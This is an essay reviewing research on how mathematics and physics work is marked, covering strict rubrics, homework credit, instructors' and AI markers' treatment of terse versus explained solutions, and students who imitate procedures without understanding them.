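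The final exam also favoured the new sections. Their students had spent months learning to finish problems and check their arithmetic, because an unfinished solution earned nothing. They had also practised on midterms structured like the final. X's conventional students had learned that a reasonable attempt earns most of the marks, but the final's rubric might give it none. If two students understand a problem equally well but one stops after setting up the right equations, their scores might differ by 20 or 30 points under conventional marking and could differ by 100 under this rubric. Averill and colleagues report scores only under the new rubric, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain under ordinary marking.

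X's later improvement doesn't settle this, because X's 2018 students also had the retakes, the Compass and a semester's practice with the rubric. We also don't know whether students stopped memorising. The instructors surveyed some sections about study habits but didn't consider the data suitable for publication, so the evidence for a change is anecdotal.

The Cornell pilot comes closer to separating these effects. In autumn 2019 Ritz and colleagues compared 93 students in a strictly marked section with 114 in a conventional one. They kept the strict rubric, partial retakes and uncollected written homework, but gave only two midterms, and they don't list the Compass among the parts they borrowed. They scored the same final exam both strictly and conventionally.

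| Scoring of the Cornell final | Strictly marked section | Conventional section | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rubric | 51.5 | 46.0 | 0.051 |
| Partial credit | 67.5 | 63.9 | 0.128 |

The gap was 5.5 points under the strict rubric and 3.6 under partial credit, but neither difference was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The sections also improved by similar amounts on a separate test of concepts. We'd expect a larger gap under the strict rubric if some of the benefit came from getting used to the rubric, but the study is too small to establish that. The strictly marked section also had the more experienced instructor, which should have helped it.

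Ritz and colleagues think they didn't match Michigan State's results mainly because they gave fewer exams. That seems likely to me, but it also suggests that strict marking does little by itself. Students could face three versions of an exam in just over a week, and many found the course more stressful. One wrote, "I am scared so I study more." Some, though, liked having another chance.

*A New Assessment Model, Modified for Use in Dynamics* (Recktenwald, Bush and Averill, 2020), a later Michigan State study, looks more favourable at first. It compared two sections of a course on forces and motion using one problem that appeared on both finals. Under the strict rubric, 68.5% of the 89 students in the section using the new model showed competence, compared with 27.1% of the 85 in the conventional section.

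Most of that difference arose at the first step, drawing a diagram of the forces and the resulting motion. In the new section, 95.5% of students drew it correctly, compared with 48.2% in the conventional section. The new section's instructor had built the whole solving procedure around these diagrams and emphasised them in class. Among students who drew the diagram correctly, 72% in the new section and 56% in the conventional one went on to show competence, a much smaller gap. Teaching students to draw the diagram may therefore explain more of the result than the marking does. Students in the conventional section also had lower grades in earlier courses, and more of them were repeating the course. Recktenwald and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary.

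In the same study, a student who left one force off the diagram and did everything else correctly could get 90% under conventional marking but zero under the strict rubric. Whether that is harsh or appropriate depends on how much the missing force reflects the student's understanding, which a fixed rule can't take into account.

The largest follow-up, *The Differing Impact of a New Assessment Framework on Student Success*, covers 1,275 Michigan State students. The average course grade was 2.34 out of 4 in the new sections and 2.52 in the conventional ones. Grades in the new sections included much less partial credit, so the lower average isn't evidence that those students learned less. Students who would have earned an A or B were largely unaffected, while those near the bottom of the C range either changed how they studied or scored well below 50% and had to repeat the course. We'd expect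 this second group to rely most on partial credit. Some of them had presumably been passing without understanding much, but we can't distinguish them by grades alone from students who understood a fair amount and made mistakes.

Together, these studies provide decent evidence that the Michigan State package works as a whole, but weak evidence that strict marking caused its success.

### Marks for homework

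The problem is simpler with homework, because teachers often give marks just for having some working on the page. In Liljedahl and Allan's interviews, 14 of the 15 students who had cheated were in classes where homework earned marks. But marks also got more students to hand something in. Where homework counted, 25% hadn't done it, compared with 40% where it didn't.

The students' methods suited the marking. Seven copied from someone else. Five pretended to have done the work, for instance by showing the teacher a page from a previous day, sometimes with the question numbers rewritten to match. Two did about half the questions and hoped the teacher would mark those. Another six had help from people such as tutors and parents but expected to fail a quiz on the work they had just completed. The same was true of one student in the unmarked classes.

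If we leave out students who skipped the homework, cheated, or got help without expecting to pass a quiz, 25 of 60 (42%) remain in the marked classes and 22 of 40 (55%) in the unmarked ones. So marks seem to have produced more homework but not more learning from it.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages. The study covered only five classes, whose teachers chose their own policies, and the classes may have differed in other ways. The interviews lasted one to four minutes, and Liljedahl and Allan relied on what the students told them. Students may also have been more reluctant to admit cheating where marks were at stake, in which case the real difference would be larger.

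Removing the marks doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Cornell's focus groups, most students said they had put off the uncollected homework until the week before an exam and then done it with the solutions open. Students in both focus groups wanted at least some credit for handing it in, whether or not it was right. Two of the three marked classes in Liljedahl and Allan's study already did something similar, using random checks for completion.

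## Who must prove understanding when the working is ambiguous

Markers can use a mark scheme to score the steps a student wrote, but it is less help with steps the student left out. Suppose a physics script contains only a few correct equations and the right answer. The student may have understood the problem, made two mistakes that cancelled out, or matched the question to a half-remembered example. The marker needs a default for such cases. If the burden of proof is on the student, the marker gives marks only for evidence of understanding, so the student loses marks for missing reasoning. If the burden is on the marker, missing reasoning loses the student few marks or none, because the marker needs evidence of error to deduct them.

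Henderson and colleagues proposed this idea to explain a puzzle in their interviews with physics instructors. Almost all the instructors said they told students to show their reasoning, yet about half marked in a way that would probably discourage it.

### Two scripts with the same right answer

The researchers interviewed 30 instructors in Minnesota, chosen at random from 107 who had recently taught introductory physics. Before the interview, each instructor solved a problem from a real final exam. In the problem, someone whirls an 18-newton stone on a string in a vertical circle of radius 0.65 metres and lets go when the stone is moving straight up. The stone has to reach 23 metres above the bottom of the circle, and the instructors had to find how hard the person must pull as the stone passes the bottom.

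A short solution uses conservation of energy to find the speed at the bottom from *v*² = 2*gh*, where *h* is 23 metres. The pull must support the stone's weight *W* and keep the stone moving in a circle, so the pull equals *W* + *mv*²/*R*, or *W*(1 + 2*h*/*R*). That gives 18 × (1 + 46/0.65), or about 1,292 newtons.

The instructors then scored several student scripts out of 10, assuming that the students were familiar with the instructors' marking. Two of the scripts reach the same answer, 1,292 newtons. The terse script has a few equations and no explanation. The explained script has a diagram and names and justifies the principles it uses, but it contains two mistakes that cancel. Its writer misread the situation and assumed that the stone moves round the circle at constant speed. Mistakes like these can cancel exactly. For example, a student who measures the 23 metres from the release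 point calculates a speed that is too high for that point but correct for the bottom.

Every equation in the terse script also appears in the explained one, with trivial changes at most, so whoever wrote the terse script might have made the same two mistakes or none.

Of the 30 instructors, 12 scored the explained script higher, 13 scored the terse one higher, and 5 scored them equally. So 40% gave students a reason to explain their work, while 43% gave scores that students could see as a penalty for explaining. Grading varied more among instructors at the same type of institution than between types of institution.

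Henderson and colleagues analysed the interviews with six instructors at a research university in detail.

| Instructor | Explained script | Terse script | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4 | On the student |
| 2 | 9.5 | 10 | On the marker |
| 3 | 6.8 | 9.2 | On the marker |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | On the marker |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 | On the marker |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | On the marker |

Every instructor except Instructor 2 said that seeing a student's reasoning helped them work out how the student had approached the problem. All six were reluctant to deduct marks without specific evidence of a misunderstanding. Instructor 5, for example, gave the terse script full marks partly because it "doesn't say anything wrong". All but Instructor 1 assumed the student's thinking was correct where the working had gaps. Instructor 2 was sure that the writer of the terse script "had in mind exactly what I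 had in mind".

A marker who is reluctant to deduct points admits that the student might be confused but can't prove it, while Instructor 2 read correct thinking into the gaps in the working and saw no ambiguity.

Most of the six instructors felt all these pressures at once, and Henderson and colleagues think that which one they acted on depended on who bore the burden of proof. Instructor 1 agreed that the terse script might be perfect but gave it 4, because nothing on the page showed that the student knew what was going on. Instructor 5 had similar doubts but gave it 10.

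The burden of proof doesn't fully explain the scores, though. Instructors 3, 4 and 6 all believed that the terse script's writer understood the physics, and all deducted points because they had told students to show their reasoning. Yet Instructor 4 scored the explained script three points higher, while Instructor 3 scored the terse one 2.4 points higher. Henderson and colleagues also inferred each instructor's burden of proof from the comments and scores it is supposed to explain. It is a useful description of how these instructors marked, but six interviews can't test whether it caused the scores.

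The interviews may also exaggerate the penalty for explaining, because the researchers had drawn boxes around the mistakes to save time. Instructors grading a large pile of exams might miss two errors that lead to the right number. Instructor 2 spoke of deducting a little "if I spotted those mistakes".

### How an explanation can lose marks

An illustrative calculation, using the scores that Instructors 1 and 5 gave, shows what a student might learn from such marking. Suppose a student is sure of the final number but thinks there is a 30% chance that a full explanation would reveal a mistake. Suppose also that either instructor would give a flawless explanation 10.

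| Marker | Terse script | Explanation with a mistake | Expected mark for explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor 5 (burden on the marker) | 10 | 7.5 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7.5 = 9.25 |
| Instructor 1 (burden on the student) | 4 | 5.5 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5.5 = 8.65 |

With Instructor 5, a student scores 0.75 marks more on average by staying silent. If the chance of a mistake is 60%, the advantage doubles to 1.5 marks. So the students whose reasoning most needs correcting gain the most by hiding it. With Instructor 1, a student scores better by explaining, even if the explanation is certain to contain a mistake.

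A student who doesn't know which of the two instructors will mark the test should explain if the chance of getting Instructor 1 is more than about 14%, because staying silent loses far more marks with a strict marker than explaining does with a lenient one. This suggests that a few strict markers could keep students explaining. But students often know who their marker is, and Henderson and colleagues point out that they compare marked tests with their classmates and soon learn what the instructor rewards.

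The calculation applies only when the student trusts the answer, because a wrong answer can still earn method marks if the steps are written down but earns nothing without them. Henderson and colleagues also studied markers and did not follow any students, so their warning that students learn to see explaining as "dangerous" is a reasonable inference from the scores rather than an observation.

### Teaching assistants and an attempt to retrain them

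Graduate teaching assistants do much of the marking at large American universities. In *From Instructional Goals to Grading Practices*, Marshman, Maries and colleagues (2016) asked 43 physics assistants who were starting their teaching appointments to mark the same two student solutions, once as quiz answers and once as homework. They gave the same solutions to another 15 assistants in their later study of training.

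| Markers | Explained script higher | Terse script higher | Same | Mean, explained | Mean, terse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 assistants, quiz | 10 | 28 | 5 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| 43 assistants, homework | 15 | 25 | 3 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 15 assistants, quiz | 7 | 6 | 2 | 7.9 | 7.1 |

The larger group clearly preferred the terse script in a quiz, while the smaller group slightly preferred the explained one, so it would be wrong to say that assistants in general penalise explanation. Members of both groups disagreed widely about the terse script. Its scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points among the 15 assistants, compared with 1.2 for the explained script.

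Nearly all of the 43 graduate students said that marking should help students learn from their mistakes. When they marked, however, over 80% considered whether the physics in the explained script was right, while only 14% considered the terse script's failure to set out and justify its approach. Yerushalmi, Marshman and colleagues (2016), in *Grading Practices and Considerations of Graduate Students*, call this a "subtractive" scheme, in which the marker starts from full marks and deducts some for each visible fault. Errors in a written explanation are easier to see than a missing explanation.

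Some assistants were lenient on purpose. One wrote that they could not tell from the terse script whether the student understood. This assistant took off a point when grading it as homework but gave it full marks as a quiz answer, because time is short in a quiz. Six of the 43 cited time or stress as a reason for their quiz score, and five simply liked the script's brevity.

Marshman and colleagues tried to change these habits in the group of 15 during a semester-long training course. The assistants marked the scripts, compared scores in small groups and discussed what marking is for. They then received a rubric that gave points for describing the problem, naming and justifying principles, applying them correctly, doing the mathematics and giving a reasonable answer. They marked again with the rubric, discussed the results, and marked once more without it at the end of the semester.

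| Script | Before | With the rubric | End of semester | Researchers, with the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Terse | 7.1 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 4.0 |

The rubric lowered the terse script's average by a point while the assistants were using it, but the effect didn't last. Only one of the 15 switched preference from the terse script to the explained one.

Even with the rubric in front of them, about 60% of the assistants gave the terse script credit for naming and justifying its principles, although it hadn't done so. One of these assistants said in an interview that he had usually answered questions that way himself and could understand what such students were trying to say. A marker who fills in the missing reasoning himself will think the script has met the rubric's requirement for evidence.

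Although 73% of the assistants wrote that the rubric would encourage good problem-solving practices, 53% disliked its inflexibility or felt uncomfortable taking marks off a correct answer. Their department gave them little reason to change, because most of the 20 faculty members interviewed there didn't require rubrics for homework or quizzes. One assistant said he used to assume that a short correct solution meant the student understood, until he talked to students who "just know this equation and just go through it".

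This was a small study with three weeks of marking activities, and the assistants weren't marking their own students' work. A course that made them use the rubric in their real classes might do better.

### Other sciences and harder courses

The habit also appears outside physics. Barney, Petcovic and colleagues (2013) interviewed nine earth-science instructors for *Do Our Grading Practices Send the Right Message?* All said they valued seeing reasoning, but only a third put the burden of proof on students, and more than half put it on themselves. A related poster, *Science Faculty Grading Practices on Quantitative Problems* (Barney and Macinta, 2012), reports that 49% of the science faculty studied graded in a way that encouraged students to show reasoning, while 34% graded in a way that students could see as penalizing it. These figures are a little better than those for the physics instructors,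 but the samples are too small to show much about differences between subjects.

Herridge, Tashiro and Talanquer (2021) studied 29 chemistry instructors marking written answers to conceptual questions. They distinguish a literal stance from an inferential one, in which the marker draws conclusions about a student's understanding that go beyond the text. The stance was significantly correlated with experienced instructors' marks, but not with novices'. Eleven of the 29 said they looked for something to give points for. One awarded a point for a sentence about resonance, a concept in chemical bonding, while remarking that the student had probably just heard the professor say it.

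Markers may also demand more reasoning when they find the material hard themselves. In *Graduate teaching assistants use different criteria when grading introductory physics*, Henderson, Marshman and colleagues also gave the 15 assistants from the training course a pair of quantum mechanics scripts. The explained quantum script averaged 8.5 and the terse one 6.6, a gap of 1.9 points, compared with 0.9 for the whirling stone problem. Only the quantum gap was statistically significant. One assistant said she could do introductory physics in her head and so assumed her students could too, but in quantum mechanics, "if they're not writing it down I kind of feel they don't know it".

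If that is the reason, the leniency is misplaced, because beginners find introductory problems about as hard as advanced students find quantum ones. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the stone question asked only for a force, while the quantum question asked students to *show* that certain energies were equally probable. A quantum solution without reasoning was therefore incomplete.

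### Whether AI markers give the benefit of the doubt

Early evidence suggests that language models err in the opposite direction from people when marking written solutions. In *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, Chen and Wan (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark typed explanations of three physics problems, each answered by 77 to 96 students. Each rubric had three yes-or-no items, such as whether the student had mentioned conservation of energy. GPT-4o marked each explanation five times, and the researchers used the most common result. With the best rubrics, it agreed with a human marker on all three items for roughly 70–80% of explanations, about as often as two human markers agreed with each other.

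GPT-4o at first applied the rubric too literally. In one problem, a spring launches a ball and ends with no stored energy. Some students sensibly left that term out of their final equation, and GPT-4o denied them credit because they hadn't mentioned it. It also missed correct descriptions of the ball's height that didn't look like the rubric's formula. When Chen and Wan added notes about these cases, the share of scripts on which GPT-4o disagreed with both human markers fell from 21.7% to 9.6%.

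Chen and Wan suggest that human markers try to reconstruct what the student was thinking, while a language model mostly compares the student's words with the rubric's. A person who sees ½*mv*² = *mgh* will infer that the student thought of energy conservation, but the model may look for the phrase. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, GPT-4o by default left it to the student to prove understanding, and the added notes shifted some of that burden to the grader.

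The students had less at stake in their explanations than the rubric suggests, because in the actual exams the course marked explanations only when the final answer was wrong.

*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes similar strictness in an AI marker for mathematics. The marker often found real mistakes but judged them more harshly than human assistants did, and it marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. On one late part of a problem, graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of 93% of solutions, while the AI marker agreed with either group on only 33%.

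Developers can choose how lenient an AI marker is. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), for example, compares marking under a "baseline" and a "liberal" policy. But if developers tune the AI marker to agree with human markers who give credit for reasoning that isn't on the page, it will learn to do the same. Developers who use language models to score other models' reasoning during training also have to choose how lenient the scoring should be.

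More recent models agree with human graders far more closely. In *What a difference two years make*, Kortemeyer (2026) had GPT-6 Astra mark 252 handwritten thermodynamics exams from ETH Zurich. The model read scans of each whole exam along with the solutions and applied 95 all-or-nothing criteria. Its instructions were to accept equivalent methods and give credit for correct work that followed an earlier mistake. The teaching assistants' total marks accounted for 94% of the variation in the model's totals, compared with 46% for the system in a 2024 study of the same exams.

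GPT-6 Astra was slightly more generous than the assistants, by nearly 2 points out of 69.5. For one calculation worth 5.5 points, a script that the assistants scored at zero gets about 1.1 points on the fitted line, while one they scored at full marks gets almost nothing extra. GPT-6 Astra may have given weak scripts the benefit of the doubt, but random variation in the assistants' marks would flatten the line in the same way, and some assistants may have missed work that deserved credit.

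Kortemeyer says some of the remaining disagreement may come from different readings of incomplete reasoning, and that independent people would have to re-mark the disputed scripts to find out. Markers can also give similar totals while disagreeing about which steps earned the marks. None of these studies ran a more direct test, which would be to give an AI marker the explained and terse scripts about the whirling stone, with no boxes around the mistakes, and see which scores higher.

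### The case for leniency

Instructors who gave the terse script full marks had a reasonable argument. An expert would write the same equations and might write little else. If most students who produce those lines understand them, full marks will usually be right, and demanding more will penalise many competent students to catch a few confused ones. None of these studies establishes what the terse script's writer understood, so we can't say whether Instructor 1 or Instructor 5 judged that student correctly.

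Leniency is also fairer when students don't know what the marker expects. Henderson and colleagues accept this, and recommend either putting the burden of proof consistently on students or basing a large part of the score on the quality of the argument. In both cases, they say, instructors must state the criteria, provide model solutions and allow enough time for a full answer.

Explaining an answer in prose is harder for some students than others. A student writing in a second language may understand the physics but struggle to explain it in a timed exam. Chen and Wan ask whether AI markers would give such students lower marks, and whether any bias would be larger or smaller than a human marker's, but they have no data on this. Markers can reduce the problem by accepting other evidence, such as a labelled diagram or a short note like "energy conserved, bottom to top". Students would still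 have to show their understanding, but wouldn't need much English to do it.

Some of the assistants in the training course objected instead that points for diagrams and lists of known quantities don't reward understanding at all. One called them "sugar coating". The researchers' own scores give this complaint some support. Both scripts received 1.5 out of 3 for conceptual understanding, and the explained one came out ahead because it earned 3.5 points for its diagram, list of quantities and statement of the principles, while the terse one earned none. A student could learn to supply all of these for any energy problem without understanding it any better. Chen and Wan similarly worry that students might try to trick AI markers with keywords and stock phrases. Requiring students to prove their understanding therefore helps only if the evidence is hard to produce without it.

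## Students who imitate a procedure without understanding it

Students can produce a lot of convincing working by copying, because most school exercises come with a procedure to follow. *Principles for designing mathematical tasks that enhance imitative and creative reasoning* (Lithner, 2017) cites a survey of common mathematics textbooks from 12 countries. Students could solve 79% of the tasks by following a procedure from the book, and another 13% by slightly changing one. Only 9% required them to construct a method.

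*A study of creative reasoning opportunities in assessments in undergraduate calculus courses* (Mac an Bhaird, Nolan and colleagues, 2017) describes an analysis of 16 introductory calculus exams from four Swedish universities. Students could have passed 15 of them by imitation alone. This kind of analysis compares exam questions with course material, so it can't show how students actually answered. But it suggests that a student who only imitates might go unnoticed for years.

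### Rules without reasons

Skemp (1976), in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, distinguished two things that teachers and pupils both call understanding. Relational understanding is knowing what to do and why, while instrumental understanding is being able to use a rule without knowing why it works. A pupil who gets a page of areas right by multiplying length by breadth will say he understands, and in the instrumental sense he does. Skemp describes a student teacher who asked a class for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards. The pupils answered 300 square centimetres, because "area is always in square centimetres".

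Skemp compares learning mathematics to learning your way around a town. A visitor can memorise a few fixed routes, or explore until she has a map of the town in her head. Someone watching her walk from her lodgings to the office can't tell which she is using until she takes a wrong turn. She will then be lost if she has only memorised the route, but can find another way if she has the map.

*A research framework for creative and imitative reasoning* (Lithner, 2008) draws a related distinction, which concerns how a student solves a particular task, while Skemp's concerns what the student knows. In imitative reasoning, the student recalls a complete answer or applies a procedure that she remembers or has in front of her. *Learning Mathematics by Creative or Imitative Reasoning* (Lithner, 2012) sets three conditions for creative reasoning: the student constructs a line of reasoning that is new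 to her or reconstructs one she has forgotten, she has arguments for why it works, and those arguments rest on mathematical properties that matter to the problem.

The last condition excludes some reasoning that students invent themselves. Suppose a student decides that 9/15 is larger than 2/3 because 9 and 15 are larger than 2 and 3. She may have come up with this argument on her own, but the sizes of the separate numbers don't determine which fraction is larger. She needs to compare the quotients, which are 0.6 and about 0.67.

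Skemp notes that people with relational understanding often use a familiar formula to save time, which is also imitation. So a teacher who sees a student imitate a procedure can't conclude that the student doesn't understand it. To tell, the teacher would need to see whether the student can do anything else when the procedure doesn't fit.

### Good marks and false rules

The best-known example of a successful pupil with false rules is Benny, a 12-year-old American boy described in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973). Erlwanger met him while visiting a class to help struggling pupils, but Benny's teacher considered him one of her best. Since second grade he had used Individually Prescribed Instruction, a programme in which pupils worked alone through exercises and took a test on each skill. An aide checked their answers against a key, and pupils needed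 at least 80% to move on.

When Erlwanger asked Benny how he got his answers, he explained his rules confidently. To turn a fraction into a decimal, he added the top and bottom numbers and put in a decimal point. This made 4/11 and 11/4 both equal to 1.5, which didn't bother him. To add or multiply decimals, he ignored the points, did the calculation, and then placed the point by counting the decimal places in the question.

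| Question | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 0.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 2 + 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 2/10 as a decimal | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Counting decimal places is the right rule for multiplication, so Benny would get good marks on a page of multiplication exercises and have no reason to doubt the rule. Skemp met a boy who had learned the same rule and used it for division, getting 0.08 instead of 8 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6.

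Benny's wrong answers on tests should have warned him, but he explained them away. He knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number, that the key listed only one form, and that the aide would mark the other wrong. From this he wrongly concluded that his other rejected answers were also correct and that the key just listed them in a different form. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the accepted answers and changed his own to match, which he called "a wild goose chase". The aide returned his work directly to him, so his teacher heard about a problem only if Benny raised it.

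The programme scored Benny's answers and not his reasoning, so his case is more a warning about answer keys than about show-your-work grading. His false rules came out as soon as somebody asked how he got his answers, which supports asking students to explain their work. But he also applied his rules consistently and could justify them to his own satisfaction. A marker who gave credit for a clear and consistent method, without checking whether it was valid, would have rewarded him for using false rules.

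*The case of the Case of Benny* (Leatham and Winiecke, 2014) found 253 publications that cite the Benny study. About a quarter of the references to the study use it to support the claim that correct answers don't imply understanding. A study of one boy is enough to establish that claim, but it can't show how common such pupils are.

Benny's unusual programme, in which he rarely discussed mathematics with anyone, may not fully explain his difficulties. *When Good Teaching Leads to Bad Results* (Schoenfeld, 1988) describes a more ordinary class, a tenth-grade geometry course in which almost everything went as intended. Schoenfeld observed the class for a whole school year, according to a Shanker Institute column about the research, *Many people think that good teaching is like pornography* (1990). He concluded that the class gave students the wrong idea about mathematics and might prevent real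 understanding, even though a visitor would have thought the teaching was good.

Lithner describes an earlier finding by Schoenfeld that suggests how this might look in geometry. Novices judged a construction correct if it looked right, whereas experts checked properties such as congruence. A student could write out a proof about congruent triangles for homework and still not think to use congruence to check a drawing.

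### A lesson in which most students copied

Benny's teacher rarely saw him work, but teachers can also misjudge students sitting in front of them. Liljedahl and Allan observed 32 students in a lesson on completing the square, which means rewriting an expression such as *x*² + 6*x* + 5 as (*x* + 3)² − 4. The teacher, whom they call Ms Duo, worked through an example, then gave the class a problem to try alone.

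| What the students did | Number of students |
|---|---|
| Ignored the lesson | 3 |
| Stalled, for instance by going to the bathroom | 4 |
| Pretended to work | 2 |
| Mimicked the example | 17 |
| Reasoned | 6 |

The mimics constantly checked their notes or the board, and most of them got the right answer. Those who didn't generally said the problem must have been different from the example. One said, "I thought I was following the rules." The six who reasoned seldom looked back at the example, and the researchers watched them solve further problems to confirm they understood the method. One of the six thought the examples might have shown him only "what kinds of questions are possible".

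Ms Duo set these problems so that students could check their understanding. Before the lesson she predicted that everyone except a couple of boys at the back would do them. Afterwards she thought she had been right, with three boys doing little and everyone else more or less on task. Liljedahl and Allan count only six of the other 29 students as doing what she intended.

Ms Duo was partly right. The 17 mimics did attempt the problem, as she said, and they told the researchers they were doing what she wanted. But she was wrong to think that their attempts tested their understanding, and plainly wrong about the six students who stalled or pretended. The findings come from a single lesson, in which two observers classified students mostly by watching them. The observers had spent time in the class before, however, and they interviewed 15 students about the behavior they had observed.

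### Comparing line N with the line before it

Students who mimic a worked example base each line of their solution more on the corresponding line of the example than on their own previous line. Liljedahl and Allan say an observer can recognise this habit. Suppose the example is *x*² + 6*x* + 5 and the new, harder problem is 2*x*² + 12*x* + 5.

| Line | Worked example | Student who mimics | Student who reasons |
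|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x*² + 6*x* + 5 | 2*x*² + 12*x* + 5 | 2*x*² + 12*x* + 5 |
| 2 | (*x* + 3)² − 9 + 5 | (*x* + 6)² − 36 + 5 | 2(*x*² + 6*x*) + 5 |
| 3 | (*x* + 3)² − 4 | (*x* + 6)² − 31 | 2(*x* + 3)² − 18 + 5 |
| 4 | | | 2(*x* + 3)² − 13 |

The mimic follows the example, halving the middle number and subtracting the square of the result, and loses one of the two *x*² terms. A student who derived line 2 from line 1 would have to account for that term. But if the new problem were *x*² + 8*x* + 5, both students would write (*x* + 4)² − 16 + 5 and then (*x* + 4)² − 11. So a grader can identify a mimic from the finished page only when the problem differs from the example in a way that changes one of the steps.

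A teacher can also watch where students look in class, but not during homework, so Liljedahl and Allan asked students how much they had worked from their notes. Of the 24 students who did their homework alone, 12 had relied on their notes. Nine of these had only mimicked the notes, and students who left questions unfinished typically said that nobody had shown them how to do those in class. The other three copied extensively at first, then worked hard until they solved the questions their notes didn't cover.

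Copying line by line works because an algorithm can be specified completely in advance, a point Lithner takes from Brousseau. No step requires a new decision or interpretation based on the one before, so a student can carry out the steps without attaching any meaning to them. This makes algorithms fast and reliable, which is useful when only the answer matters. But when the student is supposed to learn from the task, following an algorithm lets them skip the difficult parts.

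### The Umeå experiments

Lithner and his colleagues have tested whether students learn less when they practise with a ready-made method. In one task, students work out how many matches are needed to make a row of squares. The first square takes four matches, and each additional square takes three more because it shares a side with the one before. A row of *x* squares therefore needs 3*x* + 1 matches, so 20 squares need 61. One version of the task gives students the formula and an example of how to use it, while the other gives them only a picture and the question.

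In a 2014 experiment that Lithner summarises, Jonsson and colleagues divided 89 students into two groups with similar mathematics grades, cognitive test scores and proportions of boys and girls. The students practised for about half an hour on 14 sets of tasks, one group with formulas and the other without. *Creative and algorithmic reasoning* (Bergqvist and Norqvist, 2022) reports that the students with formulas got about 95% right during practice and the others just over 60%. When both groups took the same test a week later, the students who had practised without formulas did better. The difference was largest among students with the lowest cognitive scores, which contradicts the common belief that only strong students benefit from finding their own methods.

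This result alone doesn't show that those students understood more, because the test repeated the practice tasks with new numbers, and a student could answer by remembering 3*x* + 1. To check for understanding, researchers need a transfer task, which students can solve with the idea behind the practised procedure but not with the procedure itself. For example, they can replace the squares of matches with rectangles two matches long and one match high, where neighbours share a short side. The first rectangle takes six matches and each later one takes five, so twenty rectangles need 5 × 20 + 1 = 101 matches. The old formula no longer works, but a student can still count the matches each new shape adds.

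*Gaining Mathematical Understanding* (2020) reports three experiments with transfer tasks and 270 students in total. In the first experiment, separate groups practised with and without formulas. In the other two, every student practised some tasks with formulas and some without. All the students took a test a week later.

| Experiment | Type of test task | Correct after practice with formulas | Correct after practice without formulas |
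|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (137 students) | Practised | 26% | 42% |
| 1 | Transfer | 27% | 35% |
| 2 (51 students, multiple choice) | Practised | 48% | 55% |
| 2 | Transfer | 46% | 53% |
| 3 (82 students) | Transfer | 26% | 36% |

The first experiment's figures are for numerical questions. Those students also had 30 seconds to write down the formula for each practised task. Students who had used the formula throughout practice managed this 8% of the time, compared with 20% for students who had never seen it and had to construct it themselves.

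Practice without formulas had a statistically significant advantage in all three experiments, and the advantage extended to transfer tasks. This is fairly good evidence that students learn more of the underlying idea when they have to find the method themselves. The effect is modest, though. Even after practising without formulas, students got about two-thirds of the transfer tasks wrong when they had to write their own answers. In the first experiment, the advantage was half as large on transfer tasks as on practised ones, so some of it probably came from remembering particular tasks. Because every group practised, we can't tell whether working with a formula taught students a little or nothing.

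### Two objections to the experiments

Students who practised without formulas may have done better simply because their practice matched the test, which also came without formulas. Transfer tasks don't remove this problem, because they come without formulas too.

Researchers from the same group tried to separate the explanations in 2016. *Gaining Mathematical Understanding* reports an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations for similarity between practice and test, and 1.34 for the effort of finding a method. Similarity therefore seems to explain some of the advantage but not most of it. Effects on new kinds of problem will probably be smaller than 1.34, since the gap on transfer tasks in the third experiment was a little under half a standard deviation.

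The other objection is based on what students do during the test. Bergqvist and Norqvist studied ten trainee primary teachers, who each practised six sets of tasks with formulas and six without. They filmed some of the sessions and examined everyone's written solutions.

| | Sets practised with formulas | Sets practised without formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 96% | 44% |
| Correct on the test a week later | 63% | 57% |
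| Sets on which students worked out the pattern during the test | 39 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| Sets on which students tried to remember the formula during the test | 7 of 60 | 6 of 60 |

Here the test scores didn't reverse, and students used much the same strategies after either kind of practice. Bergqvist and Norqvist point out that on the tasks students had solved in practice, test scores were 64% after practice with formulas and 83% after practice without them. But the tasks a student solves without help are likely to be the ones she finds easier, so this comparison favours practice without formulas.

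This study of ten students can't overturn the test scores of several hundred, but it is more informative about how students worked. During practice, the ten used the formula every time they had one. One student looked at a formula for a while and asked, "Do I need to understand the formula?" The researcher told her she was supposed to solve the task, so she used the formula and got the right answer. A week later, with no formulas to use, the group mostly looked for patterns. Their imitation during practice was a reasonable response to the task and didn't mean they couldn't reason.

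Taking the formula away doesn't guarantee reasoning either. Bergqvist and Norqvist cite an eye-tracking study in which 6 of the 25 students who practised without formulas still seemed to search for something to copy. In their own study, some students scaled up the picture, arguing that if 4 squares take 13 matches, 20 squares must take five times as many, or 65. This method counts the end match five times, and every answer students reached with it was wrong.

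### The case for starting with imitation

Skemp favoured relational understanding, but he also acknowledged the advantages of teaching rules without reasons. Rules such as "minus times minus equals plus" are much easier to learn than the reasons for them. Pupils can also use them to get a page of right answers quickly, which can restore the confidence of those who think they are stupid. And a pupil may need a technique for science lessons before she knows enough mathematics to understand it. Skemp thought these advantages were real but mostly short-term, because pupils who know the reasons have fewer separate rules to remember and can adapt what they know to new problems.

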